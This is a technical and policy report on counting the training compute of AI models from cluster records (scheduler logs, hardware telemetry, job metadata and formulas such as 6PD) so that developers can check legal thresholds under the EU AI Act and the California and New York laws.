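# Attributing cluster compute to individual AI training runs for threshold accounting

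## What a compute threshold asks and what a cluster records

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York use it to decide which models fall under their safety rules. It is a single number, it tends to rise with a model's abilities, and a developer can estimate it before the model is finished and can be tested. Several AI companies have also used growth in training compute as a signal that a model is due for another round of safety tests. Both uses require a total for one model, but the clusters on which companies train their models record jobs, machines and hours instead. Someone at the company has to convert those records into arithmetic operations and decide which operations count toward that model.

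### Operations, chips and jobs

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program repeatedly runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers usually train in stages, starting with pretraining on a very large body of general text. Later stages include fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a scoring process rewards the better ones.

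The work runs on accelerators, chips built for this kind of arithmetic, such as graphics processors (GPUs). A data-centre accelerator of recent years has a peak speed in the region of 10^15 FLOP/s, of which real training sustains only a part. Suppose it sustains 40 per cent. One chip-hour, meaning one accelerator reserved for one hour, then yields

0.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 3,600 s = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP.

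At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 29 days on a cluster of 10,000 accelerators. The same cluster would reach 10^23 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^26 in more than nine months.

No company can run one program on 10,000 chips for a month without interruption, because chips fail, engineers change settings, and other teams want the machines. Training programs therefore save checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which training can resume. The programs run as jobs, which are units of work with a start, an end and a set of machines. Staff submit jobs to a scheduler, the software that decides which machines each job gets and when. When a job fails, the next one loads the last checkpoint and continues. A training run is all the jobs that together take one model through one stage of training, and a large model can need a great many.

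### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Article 51(2) presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider may try to rebut this presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but it carries the burden of proof. The Commission will consider how far the total exceeds the threshold when it judges such an argument, so the size of the total matters even after a model has crossed the threshold.

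The guidelines add a lower figure for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. Under the Commission's "indicative criterion", a model qualifies if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This is a rule of thumb. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify even at 10^24 FLOP, while one below 10^23 does if it is unusually versatile.

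A further threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. They take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines. An error in the original total therefore changes the threshold for every company that modifies the model.

The EU figures have so far stayed in place despite pressure to change them. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted the 10^25 figure raised to reduce the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the number by itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act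 secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that includes a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the threshold. Its list of changes, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains no amendments to Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act. By late November 2026, there was no public sign of a delegated act on the figure. The Commission has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

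The two American state laws set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, whether on integers or on floating-point numbers. Its count is slightly wider than the European one because it includes integer operations, which some chips can use for part of the work. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models "trained using greater than 10^26 computational operations" at a compute cost above $100 million. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The amended act keeps the 10^26 figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

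The three laws also differ in which stages of work enter the total.

### When the duty begins

Article 52(1) of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" of the model meeting the threshold or of the moment "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever comes first. Because of the second condition, the deadline often falls before training has finished.

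The European Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative training compute, the total over every stage that the rule counts, before the large pretraining run begins. It reasons that companies plan large runs carefully and reserve computing capacity in advance, so they can know the approximate total. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly before pretraining starts. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must closely monitor actual and expected compute use throughout training and the rest of the model's life.

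Suppose a provider plans to train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and so has no reason to notify. Some months later, it decides to add a long reinforcement-learning stage that will use another 3 × 10^24 FLOP. As the Commission reads the rule, the two-week notification period starts when that decision makes it foreseeable that the model will cross the threshold, even if the new stage has not begun. A provider that totals its logs only after finishing the model would learn of its duty too late, so it needs a forecast at the outset and a running total after that.

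The notification must give the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures and describe the method behind it, including any approximations. A provider that contests classification when it notifies must still meet the full set of duties while the Commission considers the case. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, they include requesting information, obtaining access to the model for evaluation, and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover.

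Enforcement still starts from what the provider declares. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter objecting to this from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They want the EU to build its own capacity to verify companies' claims, and compute use is one of the two examples they give.

Unlike the EU, California does not require developers to give notice when a model crosses the compute threshold. SB 53 instead places duties on frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations or have started training one with the intention of using that much. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and one with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Because the definition includes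 intended compute, a Californian developer needs to forecast how much a run will use, as a developer in Europe does under the EU's foreseeability test.

### Compute triggers in developers' own rules

Before any of these laws applied, three companies had written compute growth into their voluntary safety policies. They measured it in "effective compute", which adjusts the raw number of operations for better methods. If a new technique lets a model learn as much from half as many operations, each operation counts double.

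Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold increase as one of its triggers. Anthropic rewrote the policy around recurring risk reports in February 2026, so the fourfold rule can safely be cited only for the earlier versions. The December 2023 draft of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 revision instead lists the kinds of systems it covers, based on planned deployment and gain in capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute, and its February 2025 revision ties the frequency of testing to the observed rate of progress.

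The general trend has been away from fixed multiples. That makes sense for a company that can test its models directly, and effective compute was always hard to track. Clusters don't measure it, so a developer has to count the raw operations and multiply them by its own estimate of algorithmic progress. Any mistake about which jobs belong to the model carries over into the result.

OpenAI introduced a different kind of requirement in September 2026, when it said that frontier reinforcement-learning runs would need safety cases before they could continue. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Because the requirement applies to a run in progress, whoever applies it has to know where the run began and which jobs continue it, the same facts needed to total its compute.

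### The three records

A developer counting the compute used by a training run has three kinds of record to work from. Different systems write them for different purposes, none of which is legal compliance.

| Record | Unit of entry | Typical fields |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | One job | Job number and name, user, project account, times of submission, start and end, machines, number of accelerators, final state (completed, failed, cancelled, preempted) |
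| Telemetry | One chip at one moment | Activity of the chip and its arithmetic units, clock speed, power draw, temperature, memory in use |
| Job metadata | One program, as its team describes it | Run name, model size and design, code version, dataset, batch size, steps completed, checkpoint loaded, checkpoints saved |

The scheduler log is the most complete of the three, because a job normally cannot get machines without leaving an entry. Slurm, an open-source scheduler widely used on research and AI clusters, records each job by default once the operator has switched accounting on. Multiplying a job's accelerators by its elapsed time gives its chip-hours. But the log only shows that the chips were reserved, so a job that hangs for six hours waiting for a broken machine is logged with as many chip-hours as one that trains at full speed for six hours. The log also has no field for the model.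 It has a job name, which is whatever the engineer typed, and a project account, which several models may share.

Telemetry, the stream of automatic readings from the hardware, records what the chips were doing. The common "GPU utilisation" figure is the share of time in which at least one program was active on the chip, so it can be 100 per cent while most of the arithmetic units are idle. Counters for the units that multiply matrices come closer to measuring operations. But these readings are also recorded by chip and time, not by job, so an analyst has to match machine names and times against the scheduler log, and the match is ambiguous wherever two jobs shared a machine. Operators also tend to thin out or delete old readings, which makes it harder to account for a model whose history goes back a year or more.

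Job metadata is the only record that normally identifies a model. It comes from the training program's configuration and from the experiment-tracking software that teams use to compare results. It is also the least uniform of the three records. Teams use different labels, a crashed job may leave an incomplete entry, and a job started outside the usual tools may leave none. Metadata can also list a million steps that never ran, and only the other two records can confirm that the machines did the work.

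### One model, thousands of jobs

The European Commission chose compute as its measure partly because it finds the number "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate". That is fair for a single clean run of a known design. Deciding which compute to count is harder, because the thresholds apply to a model, and the Commission concedes that common techniques, such as merging the weights of several models, make it hard to say where one model stops and another starts. It therefore interprets "model" broadly, to include everything the provider does to develop it from the start of the large pretraining run onward.

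A cluster's records have no entry for the compute total that a legal threshold applies to. To calculate that total, a developer must assign jobs to runs and then runs to a model. A run identifier, which labels every job in the same run, is enough to match jobs to runs if the team applied it consistently. Assigning runs to a model depends on what the rule counts and on the record of which checkpoints were trained from which, which may span several teams and clusters.

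Attribution can determine whether a provider has to notify when a model is close to a threshold. Suppose the records tie 6.5 million chip-hours to a model by name. At the rate from the earlier example, this comes to 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. Another 600,000 chip-hours ran in the same months under a general research account. These are unattributed compute, meaning cluster use that the records do not tie to any run or other purpose. If those hours went into the model, the total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and the provider has two weeks to notify, but if they went into something else, it has no such duty. Settling the matter requires someone who can account for those hours, and better knowledge of the chips' speed would not be enough.

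There are three ways to estimate or check a total. An architecture-based count calculates the number of operations training requires from the model's design and the amount of data it processed. A hardware-based count multiplies the number of chips, the hours they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved, so it is only as accurate as the inventory of jobs it relies on. An external check tests whether a declared total is plausible using evidence from outside the developer's own records, such as a site's electricity use.

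## Counting from the model's design and data

For an ordinary language model, an architecture-based count comes down to six times the product of the model's size and the amount of text it processes, both of which a developer normally knows before training starts. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls this method "more precise and often preferable." *Estimation*, a guide to the public database of AI models run by the research institute Epoch AI, also counts operations this way when the details are available, and otherwise works from the hardware.

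The main advantage of an architecture-based count is that it doesn't depend on utilisation, the share of their peak speed that chips achieve, so a slow network or a hung job doesn't affect it. A hardware-based count requires an estimate of utilisation, which Epoch AI puts at 30 to 50 per cent for large training runs. An analyst who assumes 40 per cent when the true figure was 30 overstates the total by a third. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that a developer counting from the architecture can also assign each operation to the training technique that required it, while utilisation readings can't separate two programs sharing a chip.

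### Where the factor of six comes from

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all of its arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which each layer multiplies the list of numbers representing a token by a grid of weights, or parameters. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, because the product is added to a running sum. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, therefore takes two operations per parameter per token.

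The backward pass then works from the prediction error back through the layers. At each layer the program needs to know how the error would change with the layer's inputs, which it passes back to the previous layer, and how it would change with the layer's weights, which it uses to adjust them. Each of these takes a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass. That makes four more operations per parameter per token. With P for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens, training compute C is

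C ≈ (2 + 4) × P × D = 6PD.

Updating the weights adds little compute, since it happens once per batch and a batch holds millions of tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate to study how models improve with size, and the European Commission's guidelines cite the paper for the formula.

Either input can be wrong. D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters is trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion. Using the size of the dataset instead would understate D by a factor of 164.

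Which parameters to count in P is less settled. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding tables, which convert tokens into lists of numbers, while the later "Chinchilla" study counted all parameters. Looking up a row in a table takes almost no arithmetic, but in a small model the tables can hold a large share of the parameters. Epoch AI calculates the compute for the original 2017 transformer layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Putting all 210 million parameters into 6PD gives 9.5 × 10^18, about 36 per cent too much. In a model with 100 billion parameters, the difference is usually a per cent or two.

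Chip makers count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but some profiling tools count the pair as one, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. A developer who relies on such a tool without noticing the difference will report half the true figure.

### An example run

Suppose a developer trains a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. Then

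C ≈ 6 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13 = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP,

or 72 per cent of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

How much does the short formula leave out? Let the model have 80 layers and a width of 10,240, the width being the length of the list that represents each token. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a fuller count for the forward pass:

2P + 2 × layers × context × width + 2 × vocabulary × width.

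Here P excludes the embedding tables. The second term covers attention, in which the model compares each token with earlier ones in the same passage, and "context" is the passage's length in tokens. The third covers the final choice among all tokens in the vocabulary. With passages of 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, the two extra terms add 3.4 and 1.3 per cent, bringing the total to about 7.5 × 10^24. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent, so 7.2 × 10^24 is a reasonable base figure.

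### Where the formula fails

**Long contexts.** The comparisons in attention use no weights of their own, so 6PD misses them, and their cost per token grows with the length of the passage. From the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of attention to everything else is roughly

context / (12 × width).

In the example model, attention takes as much compute as all the weights together once passages reach about 123,000 tokens. If the developer used passages of 131,072 tokens for the whole run, with P and D unchanged, the total would be about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU threshold. *Performance metrics*, a guide to the widely used open-source training framework MaxText, puts attention at around 10 per cent of operations for 8,000-token passages and perhaps 90 per cent for 128,000-token passages. The second figure fits a narrow model, whereas attention's share in the example model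 would be a little over half at that length.

So far this has mattered less than it might, because developers have tended to save long passages for the end of training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens and used very long ones for only about 5 per cent of training. Erben and colleagues report that 6PD for that model is 3.8 × 10^25, about 6 per cent below a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25.

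The European Commission limits 6PD to "some dense large language models". According to a footnote, a dense model is large enough if its parameter count is well above one-twelfth of the context length, measured in tokens. This looks like a slip, because the paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the Commission cites compares one-twelfth of the context with the model's width, not its parameter count. Practically every language model passes the test as the Commission words it, since one-twelfth of even a million-token context is only about 83,000. A model with a billion parameters and a width of 2,048 would pass, yet if it trained on million-token passages with ordinary attention, 6PD would miss about 98 per cent of the arithmetic. A developer should apply the test to the width instead.

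**Mixture-of-experts models** contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so P must count only active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model of this kind from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). With active parameters, 6PD gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. With total parameters, it gives 3.2 × 10^26, which would put the model above the American thresholds as well as the European one.

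The lower figure uses the formula correctly, but only a detailed count could settle whether the model is above 10^25. The figure is 3 per cent below that threshold, and it leaves out attention on passages that grew to a million tokens, an extra module trained to predict one token further ahead, and everything after pretraining.

**Frozen layers.** Developers sometimes train part of a model and keep the rest fixed. A frozen weight still requires two operations in the forward pass and two to carry the error back through its layer, but the program skips the two that would calculate its adjustment. Erben and colleagues therefore count four operations for each frozen parameter and six for each trainable one. If the example developer froze 90 billion parameters and trained the other 10 billion on a further trillion tokens, the stage would take 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, against 6 × 10^23 with nothing frozen.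 Parameters in frozen layers that come before all the trainable ones need only two operations, because the program doesn't carry the error back through those layers. Generating text during reinforcement learning also requires only forward passes and has its own formula.

In recent models, the attention term in a compute count depends on the model's design. Some layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro merge every four tokens into one entry and attend to 1,024 selected entries, while others merge every 128 tokens and attend to all the resulting entries. DeepSeek also switched from full to selective attention partway through training. A correct count has to account for the layer type, the passage length and the phase of training.

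For its successor, even the value of P is uncertain. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in a separate memory, and it activates 8 billion per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing. With 45 trillion training tokens, 6PD gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP using the first activation figure and 4.3 × 10^24 using the second. The second is probably closer for training, because the model must predict each token, but DeepSeek gives both figures for the finished model in use. The model also has an image encoder that condenses nine image features into one before passing them to the language model, so a token count includes only one position for every nine the encoder processed.

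DeepSeek's published chart of operation counts for V4.1-Flash weights 8-bit operations at one-half and 4-bit at one-quarter. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both want every operation counted equally, whatever its precision, so a developer can't copy a weighted figure like this into a notification.

### How training frameworks keep count

The software that runs training, called a training framework, usually does these sums at every step. In each step, it feeds the model one batch of text and then adjusts the weights. MaxText adds up the operations in all the matrix multiplications of a step, divides by the time the step took, and prints the rate per chip. The code documented in NVIDIA's *bridge.training.utils.flop_utils* reads the model's dimensions from the configuration file and, during each step, totals the tokens, the squared lengths of the passages (for attention)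 and the number of image patches. It then calculates the operations from these figures, counting the backward pass as twice the forward pass. DeepSpeed's *Flops Profiler* also breaks the figures down by part of the model.

MaxText and NVIDIA's code calculate operation counts from a formula, which can be wrong, even though the counts appear in a log next to real measurements such as step time. Forgather's *Training Performance Metrics*, the documentation of a small open-source project, gives 18 operations per parameter per token, where the standard figure is 6. Its log would show 2.16 × 10^25 FLOP for the example run. MaxText used to count attention between all pairs of tokens, although each token in a language model attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Its developers later halved the attention term, so versions from before and after the change would log different counts for the same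 run.

Packing causes a larger error. To save time, developers often pack short documents into one long sequence while keeping the model from comparing tokens across documents. If a framework counts 32 documents of 4,096 tokens as one passage of 131,072, it overstates the attention operations by a factor of 32. NVIDIA's code avoids this by using the length of each document. Hardware counters can help expose such miscounts.

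For threshold accounting, the most useful entry in the log is the number of tokens processed so far, because multiplying it by 6P gives a running total of compute. Kaplan and colleagues write this total as six times the product of the number of parameters, the batch size and the number of steps. If the example run uses batches of 16 million tokens, each step uses 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, the run takes 750,000 steps, and the total at step 500,000 is 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A provider that must monitor its compute use throughout training can calculate this total at any time and project the final figure from the planned number of tokens.

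Counting tokens is safer than counting steps, because the batch size often changes. DeepSeek raised it gradually to 94.4 million tokens for V4-Pro, so multiplying all the steps by the final batch size would overcount the tokens. Token counts still depend on some small decisions, such as whether to include padding, the blank tokens that fill up short passages. Forgather leaves padding out, while NVIDIA includes it for most of the calculation.

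A counter also has to keep its total when training restarts. *Floating-point ops counting and reloading*, a contribution to the open-source framework Megatron-DeepSpeed, adds a running total and code to reload it when training resumes, since it would otherwise start again from zero. In Lightning AI's *Source code for lightning.fabric.utilities.throughput*, a programmer comments that users easily "mess up" their counters, and the program stops with an error if a logged value doesn't increase.

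### Objections

Someone has to rewrite the formula for every new design, as the DeepSeek models illustrate. This is a modest burden for developers, because the rule is still to add up the matrix multiplications and they know all their model's dimensions. Erben and colleagues recommend using 6PD for each phase of training in most cases and switching to a detailed count when the 6PD result differs significantly from the hardware-based figure. New formulas are a bigger problem for regulators, who can't check them without details of the architecture and data that companies may regard as trade secrets. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based count for regulation, partly for this reason and partly because it is simpler.

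The count also depends on the developer's honesty, because it uses the developer's configuration file and token log. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on self-reported figures and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. The configuration file is better evidence than an ordinary declaration, because the training program builds the model from it, and an auditor with access to a checkpoint can count the weights. The number of tokens is easier to misstate, because an auditor can't read it off the finished weights and has to rely on logs or compare the claim with the chip-hours.

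A figure labelled "FLOP" in a company's records is, by itself, weak evidence of the compute used. *SLDBench v2* (2026), which draws on stored records of training runs, includes one dataset whose "cost_flops" column holds parameter counts and another whose training-compute column was calculated with the formula 6PD. Regulators should therefore ask for the formula and its inputs along with the total.

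The most serious objection to an architecture-based count is that it covers only the work that someone chose to describe. Suppose the example developer trained the model on another 5 trillion tokens in a stage that nobody listed. The declared total would still be 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true total would be 1.02 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. The formula would not reveal the gap, but the scheduler log would show the missing stage as about two million extra chip-hours, at the rate of 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour used earlier.

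## Counting from chip-hours and hardware counters

A hardware-based count starts from the machines, so it covers every job that ran on them, whether or not anyone described it, including the unlisted stage of 5 trillion tokens that the architecture-based count missed. It also needs no model-specific formula, so a developer can apply it to a new design on the first day of training or to an old job whose team has left the company.

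For many jobs, chip-hours or hardware counters may provide the only count available. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe a review of large GPU clusters at NVIDIA, where they work. Training programs there could report model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the operations per second that the model's formula requires, as a share of the chips' peak speed. Only about 20 per cent of workloads did so, and the other 80 per cent of GPU-hours had no figure. A large pretraining run is more likely to report MFU than a small experiment, so the gap is probably narrower for models near a legal threshold. But smaller later stages can also push a total over the threshold, and teams are less likely to have set up reporting for those.

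### The Commission's formula

The European Commission gives the hardware-based count as

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP/s, and U the average share of that peak they achieved. The scheduler log supplies N and L, and the chip's data sheet supplies H.

Suppose the developer of the example run, which came to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6PD formula, trained the model on NVIDIA's H100 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. At 40 per cent utilisation, working backwards from the total gives

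7.2 × 10^24 / (0.4 × 989 × 10^12 × 3,600) ≈ 5.06 million chip-hours,

or 25.7 days on 8,192 chips. If the log showed 6 million chip-hours instead, either the chips averaged about 34 per cent of peak or they did work that the 6PD figure leaves out.

The number of chips often changes during a run. The Commission's method is to apply the formula to each period with a constant number of chips and add up the results. If the developer used 8,192 chips for 20 days and then 4,096 for another 11.4 days, the two periods would come to 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Assuming 8,192 chips throughout would give 8.8 × 10^24, 22 per cent too much. Adding up the scheduler log job by job avoids this mistake, since a job normally keeps the same machines from start to end.

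For a cluster with several types of chip, the Commission averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This is exact only if every type ran for the same time at the same utilisation. Calculating the compute for each type separately and adding the results avoids that assumption.

Utilisation, U, is the hardest number to get right. The Commission assumes 50 per cent in both of its worked examples of this method. In one, an image model is trained for 200,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips with a peak speed of 300 × 10^12 FLOP/s. This gives 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. At 46 per cent utilisation, the model would fall below the threshold.

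Chip-hours can settle some cases without a value for U. Setting U to 1 gives the most arithmetic the chips could have done, which is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in BF16 for the example run's 5.06 million hours. A developer that used fewer than 2.8 million H100-hours can't have reached 10^25 FLOP in BF16. For 8-bit arithmetic, which runs at twice the speed, the cutoff is 1.4 million hours. The example run is above both figures, so its developer needs a measurement of U.

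### Why "GPU utilisation" is the wrong figure

The Commission describes U as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation". Common monitoring tools use the same name for a different quantity, which NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) describes as the share of time in which any program was running on the chip.

Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, measured how far GPU utilisation departs from MFU. They did almost 3,000 single-chip training runs on six types of chip, with batch sizes from 1 to 128. As the batch size grew, MFU rose from about 1 per cent to between 28 and 44 per cent. GPU utilisation on the NVIDIA chips started at 40 to 55 per cent and levelled off near 90 per cent. On AMD's MI210 it was 100 per cent at every batch size, because AMD's software takes it from a counter that registers only whether the chip is active.

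If the example developer used 90 per cent for U, the total would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the correct figure and well above the EU threshold. GPU utilisation gives an upper bound at best, and *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019) presents it as one.

Newer chips also report "SM activity", the share of time in which a streaming multiprocessor (SM) has at least one group of threads loaded, averaged over all the SMs on the GPU. It is closer to real use, but NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the documentation for its cluster monitoring software, warns that threads waiting for data from memory count as active. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports median SM activity of about 40 per cent in two clusters. This is easy to mistake for MFU because it is close to a typical MFU for a large run, but chips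 with that reading could be doing far less arithmetic than a 40 per cent MFU implies. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) raises a similar problem with a counter called "SM utilization" and proposes eight measurements in its place.

### Measuring utilisation from the matrix units

NVIDIA's chips do matrix multiplication in Tensor Cores, which multiply blocks of numbers in a single instruction. Each multiprocessor in an H100 can do 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle in its Tensor Cores and 256 32-bit operations in its general-purpose units. Almost all training arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so Tensor Core activity is a good indicator of how much of its peak speed a chip achieves. Pedersen and colleagues use this activity to calculate overall FLOP utilisation (OFU), which requires no knowledge of the model.

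The calculation starts from a counter for tensor activity, the number of cycles in which the Tensor Cores are executing instructions divided by the total number of cycles. In a given number format, the Tensor Cores can do a fixed number of operations per cycle, so

tensor activity ≈ actual FLOP per cycle / peak FLOP per cycle.

U, however, is a share of operations per second, and the number of cycles per second varies. A data sheet gives the peak speed at the highest clock frequency, but the chip slows its clock to limit heat and power draw. Multiplying by the ratio of the two frequencies corrects for this:

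OFU = tensor activity × (actual clock / maximum clock).

In one test by Pedersen and colleagues, an H100 working continuously on large matrices averaged 1,352 MHz, against a maximum of 1,830 MHz for its Tensor Cores. At that average clock, tensor activity of 54 per cent gives an OFU of 40 per cent. Using the 54 per cent directly would overstate the total by more than a third.

The maximum clock is also easy to get wrong. The H100's general clock can reach 1,980 MHz, but its Tensor Cores run at no more than 1,830 MHz in the formats that matter for training. The published peak speed is based on the lower figure: 132 multiprocessors × 4,096 operations per cycle × 1.83 × 10^9 cycles per second = 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Dividing by 1,980 MHz instead would make the total about 8 per cent too low.

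An example in NVIDIA's documentation shows a similar gap between activity and speed. A test program on an A100 produced tensor activity of about 93 per cent but only 253 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 81 per cent of the chip's peak, probably because the chip was running at a reduced clock speed.

OFU leaves out the general-purpose units, but this hardly affects the result because matrix multiplication makes up 99.8 per cent of the operations in a transformer layer, according to a finding cited by Pedersen and colleagues. The tensor counter also includes integer matrix multiplication, which helps with California's threshold because the state counts integer operations.

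### How well OFU matches other measurements

Pedersen and colleagues tested OFU on 3,500 matrix multiplications of random sizes, running each for five minutes on an H100 or on NVIDIA's newer GB200. The number of operations in a matrix multiplication follows exactly from its dimensions, so the researchers could calculate the true utilisation from the speed. OFU was off by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points on average, depending on the chip and number format, and it was usually too high. The main reason is padding, in which the chip divides matrices into fixed-size tiles, fills the incomplete ones with zeros and does arithmetic on the zeros too. After a correction for padding, the average error was at most 1.2 points, and at least 95 per cent of the multiplications in every format were within 2 points.

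That correction required a detailed profile of each multiplication, so an operator with only a job's counter readings couldn't make it and would have to accept the larger error.

The next test used 608 real training jobs that 26 people ran over two weeks in 2025, on between 8 and 5,888 H100s. All the jobs used Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training framework, which calculates MFU from a formula. Average MFU and OFU were almost identical, at 25.1 and 25.0 per cent, but the two measures differed by an average of 6.2 points on individual jobs, and their correlation was only 0.53.

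Part of the disagreement came from errors in Megatron-LM. In one group of jobs, a mixture-of-experts model compressed each token's representation from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts. The framework counted the experts' arithmetic as if they received all 2,048, which roughly tripled the operation count. One such job, on 288 chips, had appeared to be one of the most efficient in the fleet, with a reported MFU of 54.27 per cent, but its OFU was 25.58 per cent.

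Another group used models that mixed several kinds of layer, but the framework counted every layer as attention followed by a dense network. One of these jobs reported 24.51 per cent against an OFU of 15.56 per cent. After the developers fixed the formula, the two figures agreed to within about a point in runs of a similar model. Leaving out the 82 jobs with these two errors raises the correlation to 0.78.

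The size of the disagreement varied with the size of the job. The last column below divides the average gap by the average MFU.

| Chips per job | Jobs | Average MFU (%) | Average gap between MFU and OFU (points) | Gap as a share of MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 28.7 | 7.5 | 26% |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8 | 12.2 | 51% |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6 | 2.2 | 9% |
| 128 | 48 | 24.3 | 4.5 | 19% |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1 | 9.1 | 45% |
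| 288 | 65 | 40.1 | 18.0 | 45% |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9 | 3.6 | 15% |
| 736 | 11 | 24.2 | 3.6 | 15% |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9 | 1.2 | 7% |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0 | 4.1 | 12% |
| 1,536 | 10 | 12.4 | 0.3 | 2% |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0 | 2.6 | 11% |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 11% |

Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the gap was below 5 percentage points in every group of 768 chips or more. This is encouraging, because a run near a threshold usually needs thousands of chips. For a compute total, though, the gap as a share of utilisation matters more than its size in points. When utilisation is 13.6 per cent, a gap of 1.5 points changes the total by 11 per cent.

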